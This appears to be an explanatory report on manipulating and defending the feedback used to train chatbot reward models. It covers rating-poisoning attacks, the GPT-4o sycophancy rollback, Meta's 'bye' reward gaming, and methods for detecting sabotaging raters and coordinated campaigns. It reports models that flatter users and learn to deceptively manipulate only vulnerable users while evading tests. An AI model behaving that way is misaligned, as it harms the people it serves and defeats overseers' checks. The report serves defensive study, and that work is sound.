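Bose and colleagues tested reward learning on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used an older language model, BERT, to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, reduced each list to 30 numbers, and trained a linear model to predict the scores. The linear model's vulnerability depended on two settings, the size of each update and the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Poor choices left it open to adaptive attacks, and the ceiling showed which choices were poor. This helps a developer who must choose the settings before knowing whether anyone will attack. However, a linear model with 30 inputs is much simpler than the reward models behind commercial chatbots.

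The ceiling also assumes that every rating has the same chance of being false, but an attacker can choose when to act. If half the ratings in one busy hour were false, the same calculation would give a ceiling of 0.6 for a system under constant attack at that rate. A burst alarm would help even if it could not identify the culprits. The developer could pause updates when ratings surge, or limit how much any one hour contributes. Either step would keep the share of false ratings closer to the level the calculation assumes.

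### Flattery without an attack

Sincere ratings can also make a chatbot worse. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

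OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs signal probably made the problem worse. The company called this an early assessment and reported no test of the update with only the thumbs signal removed, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its forum, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

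OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. Although some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, automated tests gave good results, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over behaviour like this even when test results are good.

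The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

An alarm on the timing of ratings would probably not have helped, because a rise in thumbs-up ratings after the release would have looked like success, and a sudden change on 24 April would have had an obvious innocent explanation. Removing suspicious accounts would not have helped either, because there is no sign that the ratings were false, and the problem was what the company inferred from them.

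Meta's hearts had a similar effect on a smaller scale. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so answers containing the word "bye" were twice as likely to get one. In the version that gave hearts the most weight, the share of answers with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. That version also received 28% more hearts. An analyst who saw only this increase might have suspected a campaign, although it came from the change in the chatbot.

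The average rating can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on user feedback could learn to recognise vulnerable users and manipulate only them, even when those users made up 2% of the total. The models behaved well with nearly everyone else, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not detect the problem.

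### Paid raters

Developers know much more about the people they pay to compare answers than about users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer or its contractor assigns each task, so it can record who did it, when they opened it and how long they took. The usual worry is that a rater is careless or has software do the work, but the same records could also reveal sabotage.

Response time is the most obvious clue. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a rater who chooses after eight seconds has probably not read them. But eight seconds is enough if one answer is in the wrong language, so it is fairer to compare each rater's time with other people's times on the same task. A normal time is weak evidence of care, since software can be set to wait. A rater who took 90 seconds over every task, whether the answers had 60 words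 or 600, would be more suspicious.

Two raters can give identical answers without colluding. If both guess at random on the same ten comparisons, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of making the same ten choices. Among 1,000 such raters there are 499,500 pairs, so about 490 pairs would match. Careful raters will match even more often, because some answers are clearly better. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence that raters aren't working independently. If only 20% of raters normally prefer the worse answer, two independent raters would almost never both choose it ten times in a row. Two raters who do might be copying each other or asking the same chatbot.

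Shift patterns are more useful for checking a single account than for finding coordinated groups. Honest raters in one office start at the same hour and work through the same batch of tasks, so a search for accounts that act at the same time could flag the whole office. If a single account is active for 24 hours without a break, several people may be sharing it, or software may be running it. A rater who speeds up and disagrees more with colleagues in the last hour of every shift may just be tired.

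To find out how often a rule that flags fast raters is wrong, a developer can mix in tasks with known answers. Suppose each rater gets 20 of these, and careful raters are right 90% of the time. A pass mark of 16 would fail more than 99% of raters who guess and about 4% of careful raters. If one rater in 20 is guessing, about 55% of those who fail will be guessers. The developer could then check whether the raters who failed were also unusually fast.

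### Planting campaigns in real rating logs

Neither Han and colleagues nor OpenAI report catching a coordinated feedback campaign by its timing. Anthropic has used timing against a different kind of campaign, in which a developer collects Claude's answers to copy its abilities. The company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 such exchanges to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The accounts had synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. This suggests that a developer with the right records can spot coordinated accounts, but 200 ratings would leave much less evidence than 150,000 exchanges.

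A developer could measure how well timing reveals manipulation by planting false ratings in a copy of its own logs. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, did something similar with Amazon reviews. They kept the real products, dates and ratings and added invented accounts that took part in planted manipulation campaigns. Each of these accounts was matched with another that reviewed the same products at the same times but took no part in manipulation, so activity alone could not distinguish the two.

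The detector first measures how far the ratings in each period differ from the usual pattern, without using information about who gave them, and subtracts the difference that chance would produce. It then adds up these scores for each account across the periods in which it took part. For thumbs ratings, suppose 60% are normally positive and a period has 50 ratings. Chance alone would move the share by about 5.5 percentage points on average. A period with 80% positive ratings would score 20 − 5.5 = 14.5, and one with 62% would score 2 − 5.5 = −3.5. An honest account's scores would tend to cancel out over time, while an account that repeatedly took part in distorted periods would build up a high total.

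In comparisons with clean twins, a manipulating account had the higher total about 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a test with several kinds of coordination, combining the totals with a check for accounts that repeatedly acted together raised the figure to 87%, from 75% for the better of the two methods alone. When the campaign barely reused its accounts, the totals did no better than guessing, and Guo and colleagues exclude one-off attacks and disposable accounts from their claims. Thumbs ratings would also give the detector less information than Amazon's five stars, which let it detect a change in the spread of ratings even when the average stays the same. With only two possible ratings, the spread can't change unless the average does.

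For a chatbot, the experiment could start with several months of ratings, each with its exact time and an account code. The developer would add campaigns of, say, 50, 200 and 1,000 false ratings, spread over an hour, a day or a month and across one, 40 or 200 accounts. It would then run a burst alarm, a count for each topic, a lockstep search and the method of Guo and colleagues on every combination. It would also have to run these detectors on the unaltered logs to measure how many alarms they raise in an ordinary week and in the week of a model launch. Staff would need to read a sample of the flagged conversations, because the original logs could contain real campaigns and some of those alarms might be correct.

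The developer should also train small models on the original ratings, on the ratings with a planted campaign, and on the ratings left after filtering. A filter that removes 150 of 200 false ratings has defeated the campaign if the remaining 50 have no effect on the model, but the results of Hillel and colleagues do not show whether 50 would be too few. Outsiders could test detection on the 33,000 Arena conversations that LMSYS released with timestamps and user codes, although people who visit a site to compare models may rate answers differently from people who use a chatbot every day.
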